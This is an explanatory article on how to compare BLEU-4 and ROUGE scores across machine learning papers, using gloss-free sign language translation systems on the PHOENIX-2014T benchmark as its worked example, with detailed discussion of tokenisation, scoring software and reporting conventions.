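# Comparing Published Benchmark Scores Across Papers When Models, Inputs and Training Differ

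## What a benchmark score is and what a comparison can claim

In machine learning, a benchmark is a fixed dataset and task on which researchers score different systems. Because the data stay the same, authors can compare their new score with older ones and present the gap as progress. The older number is often a copied score, meaning that the authors took it from an earlier paper and didn't run the earlier system themselves. Whether the gap shows progress depends on how each team computed its score, what inputs each system received, and how each team trained its system.

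These questions come up wherever papers compare benchmark scores. Sign language translation, which turns video of signing into written text, is a good place to study them because, in *Gloss-Free Sign Language Translation*, Mercanoglu Sincan, Low and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the main ideas of several leading systems in one shared codebase.

### Data, references and scores

Benchmark creators usually split their data into three sets. A system learns from the training set. Its developers use the development set to choose between designs or to decide when to stop training, and they don't use the test set until they want a final score. Someone who tries twenty designs and publishes whichever does best on the test set has partly selected for luck.

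Each test item in a translation benchmark has an input and a reference, a human-written text that a metric compares with the system's output. Sign language papers mostly use two metrics. BLEU-4 rewards output whose words, and runs of two, three and four words, also occur in the reference, and penalizes output that is too short. ROUGE-L rewards output that shares a long sequence of words with the reference in the same order, even if other words come in between. Papers usually report both on a scale from 0 to 100, but neither score is the percentage of sentences translated correctly. For example, one German reference reads "und nun die wettervorhersage für morgen samstag den zweiten oktober" (and now the weather forecast for tomorrow, Saturday the second of October). A system that wrote "sonntag" (Sunday) for "samstag" would give the wrong day but still match nine of the ten words, more than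 a good paraphrase, which might match four or five.

A baseline is the system that a new one has to beat. It may be someone else's earlier system, or the authors' own system without the new part. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run. Changing only the seed changes the score. Mercanoglu Sincan and colleagues trained their baseline with three seeds and found a standard deviation of 0.27 BLEU-4.

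### Sign language translation and PHOENIX-2014T

Sign languages have their own grammar, and a signer uses hands, face, mouth and posture at the same time, so the signs in a video do not match the words of a German sentence one by one. Many researchers have linked the two with glosses, which are written labels for individual signs, usually words of the surrounding spoken language in capitals. *Considerations for meaningful sign language machine translation based on glosses* (Müller, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from Swiss German Sign Language, KINDER FREUEN WARUM FERIEN NÄHER-KOMMEN (word for word, "children rejoice why holidays approaching"), for a sentence about children who are happy that the holidays are near.

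Glosses follow the order of the signs, which makes them a convenient intermediate step between video and sentence. But annotating 90 seconds of video takes roughly an hour, so researchers are interested in gloss-free systems, which learn without human gloss annotations. The simplest learn only from videos and their sentences. A gloss-free system has to learn which frames correspond to which words. In the field's main benchmark, an average item pairs 114 video frames with 13.7 German words, according to the survey *Machine Translation from Signed to Spoken Languages* (2022).

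That benchmark is RWTH-PHOENIX-Weather 2014T, or PHOENIX-2014T. It consists of weather forecasts that German public television broadcast between 2009 and 2011 with live interpretation into German Sign Language. The videos show only the interpreter, in dark clothing against a grey background. The dataset has nine interpreters and about eleven hours of video. It is split into 7,096 sentence pairs for training, 519 for development and 642 for testing. Its vocabulary has 1,066 signs and 2,887 German words.

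*A Sacred Bird Called the Phoenix* (Czehmann, Yazdani and colleagues, 2026), an audit of the corpus, explains that the German side is a transcript of the presenter's speech, not a translation of the signing. Speech recognition software produced the transcript, and native speakers corrected it. The interpreters translated the speech quickly and sometimes left things out, so a reference can contain information that nobody signed.

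Convenience explains much of the corpus's popularity. It is free, and its maintainers provide precomputed video features, scoring tools and documented baselines. When Müller and colleagues surveyed the field in 2022, it was the only sign language dataset with splits that everyone agreed on, and all 14 papers in the survey used it. Czehmann and colleagues estimate from citations that researchers have run more than 300 experiments on the corpus and its predecessors since 2010, with over 30 a year since 2020 and no decline in 2025. Researchers keep using it partly because a newcomer who reports only on another dataset has far fewer results to compare with. Müller and colleagues were already calling the corpus "of limited use for current research" in 2022 because it is small and covers only weather.

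### Five published scores

Five gloss-free systems serve as the running example. The oldest is GFSLT-VLP, which Zhou, Chen and colleagues presented in *Gloss-free Sign Language Translation* (2023). It first learns to match each video with its sentence and to restore masked words in sentences, then learns to translate. *SignRAG* (2026) credits GFSLT-VLP with inspiring a series of later models.

*Sign2GPT* (Wong, Camgoz and Bowden, 2024) trained a video encoder, which turns frames into numerical features, to detect content words that software had picked out of the German sentence. It then connected the encoder to a large language model and kept that model's original weights frozen. *Improving Gloss-free Sign Language Translation by Reducing Representation Density* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) added SignCL to GFSLT-VLP. SignCL is a training term that makes the features of neighbouring frames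 more similar and those of distant frames less similar.

*Factorized Learning Assisted with Large Language Model for Gloss-free Sign Language Translation* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) introduced FLa-LLM, which trained the video encoder with a small translation model, froze the encoder, and then attached mBART, a larger language model pretrained on text in many languages. *C²RL* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), from an overlapping team, trained the encoder on matching and translation at once and passed its features to mBART.

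| System | BLEU-4 on the test set | ROUGE | BLEU-4 margin over GFSLT-VLP's published score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GFSLT-VLP | 21.44 | 42.49 | – |
| Sign2GPT | 22.52 | 48.90 | +1.08 |
| SignCL | 22.74 | 49.04 | +1.30 |
| FLa-LLM | 23.09 | 45.27 | +1.65 |
| C²RL | 26.75 | 50.96 | +5.31 |

The BLEU-4 scores in the column appear to rise steadily, by more than five points in little over a year. Each score is a single number with no measure of spread, and it has meaning only on this benchmark. C²RL's method, trained separately on each dataset, scored 21.61 on a Chinese benchmark and 13.21 and 9.37 on two American ones, and we can't tell from those figures alone how much of the drop comes from harder material.

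Copying scores from one paper to another introduces small errors. NSLT, the first system on PHOENIX-2014T, is listed with 9.58 BLEU-4 in the FLa-LLM and C²RL tables and 9.00 in the Sign2GPT and SignCL tables, because it had three versions and different authors copied different ones. The 9.00 version has a ROUGE score of 30.70, but the SignCL paper lists it as 30.07, presumably a typo. Neither discrepancy affects any paper's conclusions, but they show that copied scores may get little checking.

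### Three kinds of claim

When authors write that their system "outperforms" another, they may be making any of three claims, and each needs different things to be equal.

A **score claim** is the claim that one system's output scores higher than another's under the same scoring. Both systems must be scored on the same test videos and references, with the same treatment of capitals and punctuation and the same metric, settings and software, but their training can differ. Whether the scoring matched can be hard to verify from published papers. Mercanoglu Sincan and colleagues found that neither the FLa-LLM paper nor the C²RL paper specifies its BLEU software. Müller and colleagues saw the same problem in the gloss literature, where authors copied scores without knowing whether the evaluation procedures matched. A score claim must also specify the metric, since FLa-LLM scores higher than SignCL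 on BLEU-4 but nearly four points lower on ROUGE.

A **system claim** is the claim that one complete system does the task better than another. Besides equal scoring, it requires that both systems face the same task, with the same kind of input at test time and the same rules about outside data and human labels, and that the difference be larger than chance would produce. The systems can differ internally in any way, because someone who wants a working translator does not care whether it improved through a clever training idea or a bigger language model. That person does need the score to track quality, which, according to Czehmann and colleagues, assumes that the metric approximates users' judgement and that results on the test set carry over to the uses people have in mind.

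A **method claim** is the claim that a particular new component or training idea caused the gain. It is usually a paper's main claim, and it is the most demanding of the three because it requires a controlled comparison, an experiment in which the systems differ only in the thing being tested. In one such comparison, Ye and colleagues retrained GFSLT-VLP from its official code and got 21.25, then added SignCL, by their account the only change, and got 22.74. This design is suitable for a method claim, though a reviewer may still ask about seeds.

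Chen and colleagues compare FLa-LLM's score of 23.09 with the published 21.44 of GFSLT-VLP and list an improvement of 1.65. If both teams scored their output in the same way, the claim about the scores holds. But the paper argues for training in two stages, with the encoder frozen before the large language model is introduced, and the two systems also differ in other ways. GFSLT-VLP translates with three layers of mBART, while FLa-LLM uses twelve. GFSLT-VLP uses one optimiser (the algorithm that updates the weights) throughout training, while FLa-LLM switches to another for the second stage. FLa-LLM also has a narrower video encoder, a larger batch size when learning to translate, and a different way of thinning out the frames. Any of these differences might change the score by a point or two.

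The FLa-LLM paper itself contains evidence that the choice of language model is worth more than that. With mT5-Base, another pretrained multilingual model, in place of mBART, the same two-stage training scored 19.71, which is below GFSLT-VLP. With mBART's architecture but random starting weights it scored 16.19. (These are test-set scores, and the authors give them as their reason for choosing mBART, which is the kind of decision that a development set is for.)

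Chen and colleagues do have a controlled comparison for their idea, in which two-stage training scored 23.09 and training the encoder and language model together scored 12.90. This large difference is good evidence that their combination of encoder and language model needs the two stages. It does not show that two-stage training beats GFSLT-VLP's matching of videos and sentences, because neither side of the experiment uses that matching. When Mercanoglu Sincan and colleagues implemented both ideas in their shared codebase, two-stage training scored 19.84 and the GFSLT-VLP baseline scored 21.97, though they did not copy every original setting. The method claim therefore fails as an explanation of the 1.65 points, although some version of two-stage training may still prove to score higher.

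When Zhou and colleagues introduced GFSLT-VLP, they reported a gain of 5.70 points over GASLT, the best earlier gloss-free system in their table, which scored 15.74. Their network scored 19.66 without the pretraining named in the paper's title, so pretraining added 1.78 points and the other 3.92 came with the rest of the system. A margin between papers can also understate an idea's contribution. Sign2GPT beats GFSLT-VLP by 1.08 points, but Wong and colleagues found that it scored only 19.42 without its own pretraining step, so that step added 3.10 points within their system.

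A paper can show that a method helps without reporting a record score. Ye and colleagues also added SignCL to a much older translation model and raised its score from 10.73 to 13.51. No one would deploy that system over the others in the table, but the experiment is still evidence that the training term helps.

### The order of checks

A reviewer starts with quick checks that could invalidate the comparison. The first is how each team computed BLEU-4, and then ROUGE, because if the scoring differed, the scores may not support any claim. Next come the test set and its references, since a fault there affects every system in the table, though not necessarily equally. The reviewer then compares the form of each system's input and its supervision, meaning the labels, paired texts or rewards from which it learned. If those differ, the two teams may not have been attempting the same task.

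After that, it becomes worth trying to separate the effect of the new method from the effects of the architecture and the training recipe (the optimiser, learning rate, batch size and other settings of a training run), and checking whether the difference is larger than a change of seed would produce. A significance test done earlier may precisely establish a difference that has five possible causes. Tables that collect results from many papers come last, because any row can have any of these problems.

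## Checking how BLEU-4 was computed

A reviewer can compare two BLEU-4 scores in a table, such as 22.74 and 21.44, only if both were calculated the same way. BLEU counts tokens, but its formula doesn't specify which text to use or how to split it into tokens. Research teams have made these choices differently, which often changes the score by as much as the gains that papers report.

### The formula

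Papineni, Roukos and colleagues introduced the metric in *Bleu* (2002). For each length from one to four tokens, the software computes an n-gram precision, the share of the output's n-grams (runs of n tokens) that also occur in the reference. It clips the counts, so an n-gram counts as a match at most as many times as it occurs in the reference. For example, if the reference is "morgen regnet es im norden und im westen" (tomorrow it will rain in the north and in the west), an output of "im" repeated eight times would have a one-token precision of 8/8 without clipping but 2/8 with it, because the reference contains "im" only twice.

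Precision alone favours very short output. "Morgen regnet es im" has perfect precision at every length even though half the forecast is missing. BLEU therefore includes a brevity penalty, BP, which is 1 when the output is at least as long as the reference and shrinks as the output gets shorter:

$$\text{BLEU} = BP \cdot (p_1 \, p_2 \, p_3 \, p_4)^{1/4}, \qquad BP = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c \ge r \\ e^{\,1 - r/c} & \text{if } c < r \end{cases}$$

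Here $p_n$ is the clipped precision for n-grams of length n, c is the number of tokens in the output, and r is the number in the reference. The four-word output has a brevity penalty of $e^{1-8/4}$, or 0.368, and scores 36.8 on the usual 0–100 scale.

The fourth root makes the score a geometric mean of the four precisions, so one low precision pulls the score down. Suppose a system's only error is writing "süden" (south) for "norden". Seven of the eight words match, but the wrong word also spoils two of the seven 2-grams, three of the six 3-grams and four of the five 4-grams. The precisions are 7/8, 5/7, 3/6 and 1/5, their product is 0.0625, and BLEU is 50.0. If the error were in the last word instead ("osten" for "westen"), BLEU would be 84.1, because the last word belongs to only one n-gram of each length.

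Sign language papers often report BLEU-1 through BLEU-4. BLEU-1 counts only single words, BLEU-2 adds pairs, and so on. Machine translation papers call BLEU-4 simply BLEU, as *Sign Language Translation from Instructional Videos* (2023) notes in a footnote.

The columns in a results table are easy to mix up. *Rethinking Sign Language Translation* (2026) lists SignCL with 22.62 BLEU-4 and 16.16 ROUGE-L on the standard split of CSL-Daily, a Chinese benchmark of everyday sentences. In the table of published results that Mercanoglu Sincan and colleagues compiled, 22.62 is SignCL's BLEU-3, 16.16 is its BLEU-4, and its ROUGE is 48.92. Someone almost certainly read the numbers one column off. A ROUGE-L below BLEU-4 should have looked odd, since ROUGE is about twice BLEU-4 for all five PHOENIX-2014T systems in the running example.

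### What one full stop does

Adding a space and a full stop to the end of both the reference and the output with "süden" does not improve the translation, but it adds one n-gram of each length, and in this example all four new n-grams match.

| | 1-grams | 2-grams | 3-grams | 4-grams | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the full stop | 7/8 | 5/7 | 3/6 | 1/5 | 50.0 |
| With the full stop | 8/9 | 6/8 | 4/7 | 2/6 | 59.7 |

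The effect is much smaller over a whole test set. BLEU software adds up the matches and the n-grams across all sentences before dividing, rather than averaging sentence scores, so the added stops are a small share of the total. Longer n-grams that contain a stop also match less often than in the example, where both texts happen to end in the same three words. If every output and every reference ends in a stop, the stop always matches as a single token, but a pair such as "westen ." matches only when the last word is right, and the 4-gram only when the last three words are right.

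*Beyond BLEU* (Ranum, Fish and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 642 test references in PHOENIX-2014T contain 7,816 tokens, or 12.2 per sentence. If a system's output is equally long and its 1-gram to 4-gram precisions are 42%, 24%, 16% and 12%, its BLEU is 21.0. Adding a matching full stop to each sentence raises the 1-gram precision to 46.4%. If the new longer n-grams match as often as the old ones did, the other three precisions stay the same and BLEU rises to roughly 21.5.

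Under that assumption, the gain is about half a point. It would be larger for a system that is good at sentence endings, while a system that always got the last word wrong would lose points. Half a point is small, but the published scores of Sign2GPT, SignCL and FLa-LLM are all within 0.57 points of one another.

### The same translations with different scores

Machine translation researchers ran into this problem well before sign language researchers did. In *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, Post (2018) scored the output of a single system from the 2017 competition of the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) after processing the text in several ways, each applied to both output and references. For German to English, the score was 31.2 with a widely used tokeniser, 31.7 when hyphenated compounds were also split, and 33.0 when WMT's official scoring script did all the tokenisation,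 a range of 1.8 points for the same translations. Across twelve language directions, the range averaged about one point. Ignoring capitalisation raised the 33.0 to 34.2.

A reader can't correct for a difference in tokenisation by subtracting a fixed amount. The official script gave a higher score than the ordinary tokeniser for English to German (26.6 against 25.8) but a lower one for English to Russian (32.0 against 33.3).

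Post also simulated a mistake in handling rare words, which many older systems replaced with a placeholder for "unknown word". If a team also replaces rare words in the references, two different words become identical and count as a match. This raised the English-to-Finnish score from 22.2 to 25.4. Such accidents do happen, and an early version of Post's own workflow processed the references by mistake, which shifted scores by half a point.

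The number of references also affects the score. The same system scored 22.04 for English to Finnish with one reference and 25.25 with two, because each n-gram had two chances to match. PHOENIX-2014T has one reference per video, so this mainly affects comparisons across datasets, which are a bad idea anyway.

Post checked which treatment seven influential papers had used and found that four were unclear. One of those four was the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind most current language models.

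Post's remedy was SacreBLEU, a free program that does the tokenisation itself. Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021) showed in *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* that it doesn't fully solve the problem. They took two systems' output from WMT's 2020 competition, processed the output and references in ways common in the field, and scored every version with SacreBLEU.

| Processing before scoring | Japanese to English | Chinese to English |
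|---|---|---|
| None | 25.5 | 36.6 |
| All letters lowercase | 26.9 | 38.2 |
| Uniform punctuation | 25.5 | 37.8 |
| Tokenised | 26.7 | 37.1 |
| Tokenised, uniform punctuation | 26.8 | 38.5 |
| The same with "aggressive" tokenisation | 27.8 | 39.5 |

The first system gained 2.3 points and the second 2.9, though their translations did not change. In the Japanese competition, the top system by BLEU scored 26.6, 1.1 points above the runner-up, which is the system in the table. Someone who processed the runner-up's text and copied the winner's score from elsewhere would have ranked them in the wrong order.

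Smaller units probably explain part of the gain, because fragments of words and loose punctuation marks match more easily than whole words. Translation systems often work internally with pieces of words. In the extreme case, which the blog post *Computing and reporting BLEU scores* describes, scoring those pieces before joining them into words gives a very high BLEU. In the same coursework example, scoring tokenised text with SacreBLEU's own tokeniser switched off gave about 3 points more than the standard procedure.

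### Conventions in sign language papers

The German text in PHOENIX-2014T is lowercase, already tokenised and without punctuation, which surprised Müller and colleagues because translation corpora usually come as ordinary text. This avoids some of the usual problems in computing BLEU, since there are no capitals to ignore or commas to split off. However, Mercanoglu Sincan and colleagues found that many teams append a space and a full stop to each sentence, which artificially inflates BLEU, according to their paper. They kept the full stop in their own scoring so that they could compare their results with earlier ones. Papers rarely mention the added full stop, so a reader has to infer it from sample translations or the code.

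Papers differ on whether they add the stop. Robotka, Rák and colleagues (2026), in *Corpus Augmentation for Sign Language Translation via LLM-Guided Video Stitching*, add it and say so, calling it the PHOENIX convention. Months later, Ranum and colleagues scored against the references exactly as the corpus provides them. They got 22.2 for a GFSLT-VLP model trained and released by Mercanoglu Sincan and colleagues, who had reported 21.97 with the stop. These scores can't show whether the stop makes a difference, because 21.97 is an average over three training runs, while Ranum and colleagues tested one trained copy and generated its translations with their own software.

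CSL-Daily is in Chinese, which is written without spaces between words, and papers often count single characters as tokens. This gives higher scores than counting words, since a partly correct word still gets some credit. It also leaves more room for scores to differ between programs. Mercanoglu Sincan and colleagues scored one GFSLT-VLP model with two popular programs and got 10.41 from nlg-eval and 11.66 from SacreBLEU. The published score for GFSLT-VLP is 11.00, so their reproduction scores lower than the original with nlg-eval and higher with SacreBLEU. They list nlg-eval as the program behind the published score, which makes 10.41 the number to compare. The 1.25-point gap between the programs is larger than the 0.81 points that SignCL's training term added to this baseline in the same codebase. On PHOENIX-2014T the two programs agreed, presumably because its text needs little tokenising.

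Spacing can change a BLEU-4 score by more than a point. In the experiments of Ranum and colleagues, the systems wrote Chinese with a space between characters while the references had none, and BLEU-4 was zero until the researchers removed the spaces. A zero is easy to notice, but readers could not tell from the score that the researchers also converted Chinese punctuation marks to their Western forms in both texts.

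#### Scoring glosses

Some papers also apply BLEU to sequences of glosses, for example when a system translates German into glosses. This use produces the largest discrepancy. When Müller and colleagues scored one sequence of seven glosses against a reference of ten, they got 25.61 with SacreBLEU's standard tokeniser and 10.18 with the tokeniser switched off.

The asterisks in the glosses are the cause. The corpus adds an asterisk to a gloss when the signer deviated from the sign's dictionary form, as in HAMBURG1* STADT2*, and the tokeniser treats each asterisk as a separate token. The output grows from 7 tokens to 11, and three of the four added tokens are asterisks that match asterisks in the reference. The asterisks also create longer matches. Without tokenisation, the output and the reference share one pair of consecutive glosses and nothing longer, but with it they share five pairs of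 consecutive tokens, three runs of three and two runs of four.

The 10.18 also needs checking, because the BLEU-4 formula gives zero when no 3-grams or 4-grams match. SacreBLEU avoids this by smoothing, which here means counting half a match for the shortest n-gram length with no matches and a quarter of a match for the next. Over hundreds of sentences, some 4-grams nearly always match and smoothing has no effect, but a single sentence can score above zero only because of smoothing.

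Müller and colleagues recommend turning the tokeniser off for glosses and note that nobody has tested whether BLEU is a good measure of gloss quality. The 15-point difference in the example comes from a single sentence in another corpus, so readers shouldn't expect the same difference on PHOENIX translations.

Readers could seldom have checked these details in the 14 gloss translation papers that Müller and colleagues surveyed. All 14 reported some form of BLEU, but Müller and colleagues could identify the program that computed it for only five of the 14, three of which used SacreBLEU. They judged that only four papers gave enough detail about the calculation.

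### Reading a SacreBLEU signature

With most older scoring scripts, authors tokenise the references themselves. SacreBLEU takes untokenised text and applies its own tokeniser to both the system output and the references. For WMT's test sets, it also downloads the references, so the user never has to handle them. It prints a metric signature with the score. Mercanoglu Sincan and colleagues give theirs as `nrefs:1|case:mixed|eff:no|tok:13a|smooth:exp|version:2.2.0`.

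| Field | Meaning | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| nrefs:1 | Number of references per sentence | More references give higher scores |
| case:mixed | Capitals count; "lc" means that the program ignored them | Ignoring capitals often adds a point or so, but does nothing to lowercase text |
| eff:no | The program keeps all four n-gram lengths even if one has no matches | Matters mainly for single sentences |
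| tok:13a | The tokeniser, here a copy of the one in WMT's official script | Can be very large |
| smooth:exp | The method for n-gram lengths without matches | Usually none on a full test set |
| version:2.2.0 | The release of the program | Usually none, but it lets others repeat the calculation |

Other tokenisers include "zh" for Chinese, "char" for single characters and "none". The choice matters most for languages written without spaces. In an example from SacreBLEU's documentation, a Japanese translation scores 2.1 with 13a and 14.5 with a Japanese tokeniser. Some signatures also contain "bs" and "seed" fields, which describe how confidence intervals were calculated and don't affect the score. The short form of a signature abbreviates the field names, so "c:mixed" means the same as "case:mixed".

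If two papers have matching signatures, the program applied the same counting rules to whatever text each team gave it. This rules out many of the differences that Post measured, which an unexplained "BLEU-4" does not. A mismatch is a reason to look closer, but it doesn't prove that the scores differ. On CSL-Daily, for example, Mercanoglu Sincan and colleagues got the same score with 13a and zh.

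Scores with identical SacreBLEU signatures may not be comparable, although Marie and colleagues write in a footnote that they are. In their own experiment, they changed the text before SacreBLEU received it, and none of the fields above would show that the output had already been lowercased or tokenised. The full stop on PHOENIX-2014T is the same kind of change. Robotka and colleagues print a complete signature, with version 2.6.0 and otherwise the same fields as in the table. The signature does not record the full stop, so readers know about it only because the paper also mentions it in a sentence.

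The signature may also leave out the test set. Post's first version included it, with entries for the language pair and for "wmt14". This was useful because WMT had released two versions of that English-German test set, one with 2,737 sentences and one with 3,004. In the examples for version 2.0.0 in SacreBLEU's documentation, the signature lacks these entries even when the user selects a WMT test set by name. Researchers using PHOENIX-2014T supply the reference file themselves, so readers have to take its contents on trust.

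If a paper reports only that it used SacreBLEU, it could mean the original or Lightning AI's *Sacre BLEU Score*, a separate implementation that follows the original's behaviour but leaves smoothing off by default. The two should agree on a full test set but may differ on short texts.

SacreBLEU prints a line beside the score that is more informative here than the signature, although papers seldom include it. It gives the four precisions, the brevity penalty and the total lengths of the output and references in tokens. The reference length should be 7,816 for the PHOENIX-2014T test set as distributed, or 8,458 if a team has added a full stop to each of the 642 references. Any other number means the team changed the references in some other way or scored a different set of sentences.

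### What to look for in a paper and its code

The best evidence is the system's output. If the authors have released their translations as a text file, a reviewer can score them against the original references, with and without the final full stop, without relying on anyone's description. A signature together with a sentence about what the authors did to the text before scoring is the next best evidence. Sample translations help a little. If they all end in a space and a full stop, the authors probably scored them that way, though the examples may have been tidied for the table and differ from what the scoring program received.

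The reviewer starts at the line of code that calls the BLEU function and traces both inputs back to their source. The references should come straight from the dataset's files, but many systems first pass them through the model's own tokeniser and back into text, which can change spacing or lose rare words. Robotka and colleagues, for instance, disclose that they had to strip a language marker used by mBART from the references as well as from the output. Removing the marker is correct, but its presence shows that reference text can pick up material from the model's data pipeline. If the tokeniser has a reduced vocabulary, the reviewer should also check the references for placeholders, because Post got inflated scores from references that contained them.

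Another check is whether the code scores the whole test set at once, because averaging over sentences or batches gives a different number from corpus BLEU, even with identical settings. If the code calls the older script multi-bleu.perl, the score also depends on how the authors tokenised their text. The script prints a warning that other groups are unlikely to be able to reproduce the score. *Computing and reporting BLEU scores* advises reviewers to object to the use of that script and to any paper that leaves unclear how, and on which text, its authors computed BLEU.

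The evidence is incomplete for the five systems in the running example. Mercanoglu Sincan and colleagues list nlg-eval for GFSLT-VLP and SacreBLEU for Sign2GPT, and both systems have public code. They assume that SignCL also used nlg-eval, since its paper says it followed GFSLT-VLP's settings, but SignCL's code is only partly public. The FLa-LLM and C²RL papers don't name their BLEU software, and neither system has public code. Both come from teams that overlap with GFSLT-VLP's, so they may well have reused its scoring, but readers can't confirm this.

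When the evidence is missing, the score claim is unverified but not necessarily false. The size of a lead then affects whether a scoring difference could explain it. An undisclosed full stop could plausibly account for the ranking of Sign2GPT, SignCL and FLa-LLM, and for perhaps half of Sign2GPT's lead over GFSLT-VLP, but not for C²RL's lead of 5.31 points. Tokenisation and capitals are also unlikely to explain C²RL's lead, because they would change little in the PHOENIX text. A faulty reference file could explain it, but there is no sign of one and a reviewer should not assume it.

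Differences in how BLEU-4 is computed affect comparisons within one paper much less. If a paper scores its full system and its baseline with the same code, an odd tokeniser or an extra full stop affects both scores, and the difference between them is still meaningful. FLa-LLM's own test of two-stage training is therefore informative whichever BLEU program it used, but its comparison with GFSLT-VLP's copied score is in doubt.

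A reviewer who can still contact the authors should ask for the output file, the signature and the longer score line. If the paper ranks its system against copied scores, the authors can score their own output with and without the full stop and report both scores. This requires no retraining. If the system leads only under the convention that gives it the higher score, and nobody knows which convention the earlier paper used, the authors should drop the claim that it scores higher.

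## Checking how ROUGE was computed

Most sign language papers report ROUGE alongside BLEU-4. A SacreBLEU signature doesn't cover ROUGE, so a paper can fully document its BLEU calculation without explaining how it computed ROUGE. SignCL's published lead over GFSLT-VLP is 1.30 points in BLEU-4 but 6.55 in ROUGE, and some of the ROUGE lead may come from differences in how ROUGE was computed.

### ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L

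*ROUGE* (Lin, 2004) introduced a family of measures for comparing a machine-written summary with a human one. ROUGE-1 counts the single words that the two texts share, and ROUGE-2 counts the shared pairs of consecutive words. ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence, the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. In sign language papers, "ROUGE" alone normally means ROUGE-L.

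Dividing the matches by the length of the output gives precision, and dividing them by the length of the reference gives recall. An F-score combines the two. For ROUGE-L, if the longest common subsequence has L words, the output n words and the reference m words, then

$$P = \frac{L}{n}, \qquad R = \frac{L}{m}, \qquad F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,R}{R+\beta^2 P} = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,L}{n+\beta^2 m}$$

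The weight β sets how much recall counts relative to precision. At β = 1 they count equally, and the result is called F1.

The output "morgen regnet es im westen" (tomorrow it will rain in the west) can be scored against the earlier reference, "morgen regnet es im norden und im westen". All five output words occur in the eight-word reference in the same order, so precision is 1, recall is 0.625 and F1 is 0.769, or 76.9 on the usual scale. The same output scores only 41.7 on BLEU-4, mostly because of the brevity penalty.

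A second output, "im westen regnet es morgen", has the same words and the same meaning in a different order:

| Output | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| morgen regnet es im westen | 76.9 | 72.7 | 76.9 |
| im westen regnet es morgen | 76.9 | 36.4 | 30.8 |

ROUGE-L allows gaps between matching words, but the words must appear in the same order. If a translation swaps the reference's phrases "regnet es" and "im westen", ROUGE-L counts only one of them. Lin pointed out this weakness in 2004, but Mercanoglu Sincan and colleagues describe ROUGE-L as suitable for translations with flexible word order.

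### The weight β

Lin's paper doesn't settle on one value of β. At the Document Understanding Conference, a series of summarisation competitions, the organisers set it so high that only recall counted, while Lin's own worked example uses 1. F1 has since become the norm, but a popular package for scoring image captions uses 1.2. This is what the change does to the five-word output, and to the same pair of texts with their roles exchanged:

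| | Precision | Recall | F1 | F with β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-word output, 8-word reference | 1 | 0.625 | 0.769 | 0.738 |
| 8-word output, 5-word reference | 0.625 | 1 | 0.769 | 0.803 |

The direction of the error depends on output length. With β = 1.2, a reference word counts 1.44 times as much as an output word in the denominator. Compared with β = 1, this lowers the score when the output is shorter than the reference and raises it when the output is longer. If they are equally long, β makes no difference.

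The formula can be read in at least one more way. Lin mentions the ratio of precision to recall when defining β, and *Evaluate Summarization* (Leite and Soares, 2023), from Google's documentation, substitutes that ratio for β. With that substitution, both rows of the table come to 0.699.

### How papers report ROUGE

*Rogue Scores* (Grusky, 2023) searched 100,582 machine learning papers, found 2,834 that computed ROUGE and reviewed 831 codebases linked to them. A paper met the study's basic reproducibility criteria if it named its ROUGE package and parameters, named a package that has no parameters, or came with code for the complete ROUGE evaluation. Only 20% of the papers met these criteria, only 35% cited any ROUGE package, and only 5% listed their parameters.

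Of the papers that cited a package, 76% cited one with scoring errors. Grusky found these errors by running 17 packages on about 13,000 summaries and comparing every score with that of ROUGE-1.5.5, Lin's original program. Only one package contained an implementation that always matched, and it also contained a faulty implementation with the same name.

"Incorrect" covers a wide range of faults, so the 76% is not the share of papers with badly wrong scores. One package, which 125 papers cite, matches the original perfectly when stemming is on. Its fault is that users can't turn stemming off. Another package scored every summary wrongly. Both are called pyrouge, so readers can't tell from "we used pyrouge" alone which one produced a paper's scores.

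Grusky estimates that more than 2,000 papers used faulty software, assuming that papers citing no package used the same packages, in the same proportions, as papers that cited one. Grusky also compares the paper's 20% figure with replication rates from other sciences, such as 39% in psychology. I'd put no weight on that comparison, because the psychologists repeated the experiments, while Grusky checked whether papers and code contained enough detail.

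### One baseline under different settings

Grusky also measured how much the unreported settings affect scores, by scoring one simple baseline, Lead-3, and changing only the ROUGE configuration. Lead-3 uses the first three sentences of a news article as its summary. The starting configuration was F1 from ROUGE-1.5.5 with default settings.

| Change in scoring | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
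| Stemming on | +1.68 | +0.54 | +1.31 |
| Common function words removed | −2.21 | −0.58 | −0.99 |
| Sentence splits missing | no effect | no effect | −11.17 |
| β = 1.2 instead of 1 | +1.33 | +0.61 | +1.21 |
| Recall instead of F1 | +10.88 | +5.00 | +9.92 |
| *For scale: average gap between the top five models* | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.53 |

Stemming cuts off word endings so that words like "rains" and "raining" match. Grusky suspects that about half of published scores were computed with it. Turning it on raises a score by roughly three times the average ROUGE-1 gap between leading models.

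The 11.17-point loss comes from how ROUGE-L scores texts with several sentences. It compares each reference sentence with every output sentence and pools the matching words. Without sentence boundaries, the program treats each summary as one long sentence, so matching words count only if they appear in the same order in both texts. This shouldn't affect PHOENIX-2014T, where each item is one sentence. Grusky's other figures may not apply to German weather forecasts either, since they come from one English dataset and one model.

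Grusky then showed how much the choice of software can change a score. Lead-3 scores 40.34 ROUGE-1 with the original program but 73.89 with one of the pyrouge packages at its default settings. The best of five leading models in the comparison had a published score of 47.78. A bug makes the package count every character as a word, and characters match far more often than words do. Because the package runs ROUGE-1.5.5 internally, an author could truthfully write that the score came from the original program.

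### The captioning package

The β of 1.2 comes from *rouge.py* (Vedantam, 2015), the ROUGE-L code in a package for scoring image captions. Grusky concludes from the version history that someone confused two options of the original program. One sets the balance between precision and recall. The other, set to 1.2, belongs to ROUGE-W, a variant that gives extra credit for consecutive matches. But a comment in the code attributes the value to a "discussion with Hovey", Lin's co-author on earlier work, so it may have been deliberate. Either way, a reader who sees "ROUGE-L" will probably assume F1.

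Grusky writes that the error inflates scores in hundreds of papers. That fits Lead-3, whose summaries have much higher recall than precision, but the error lowers the scores of captioning or translation systems whose output is shorter than the reference.

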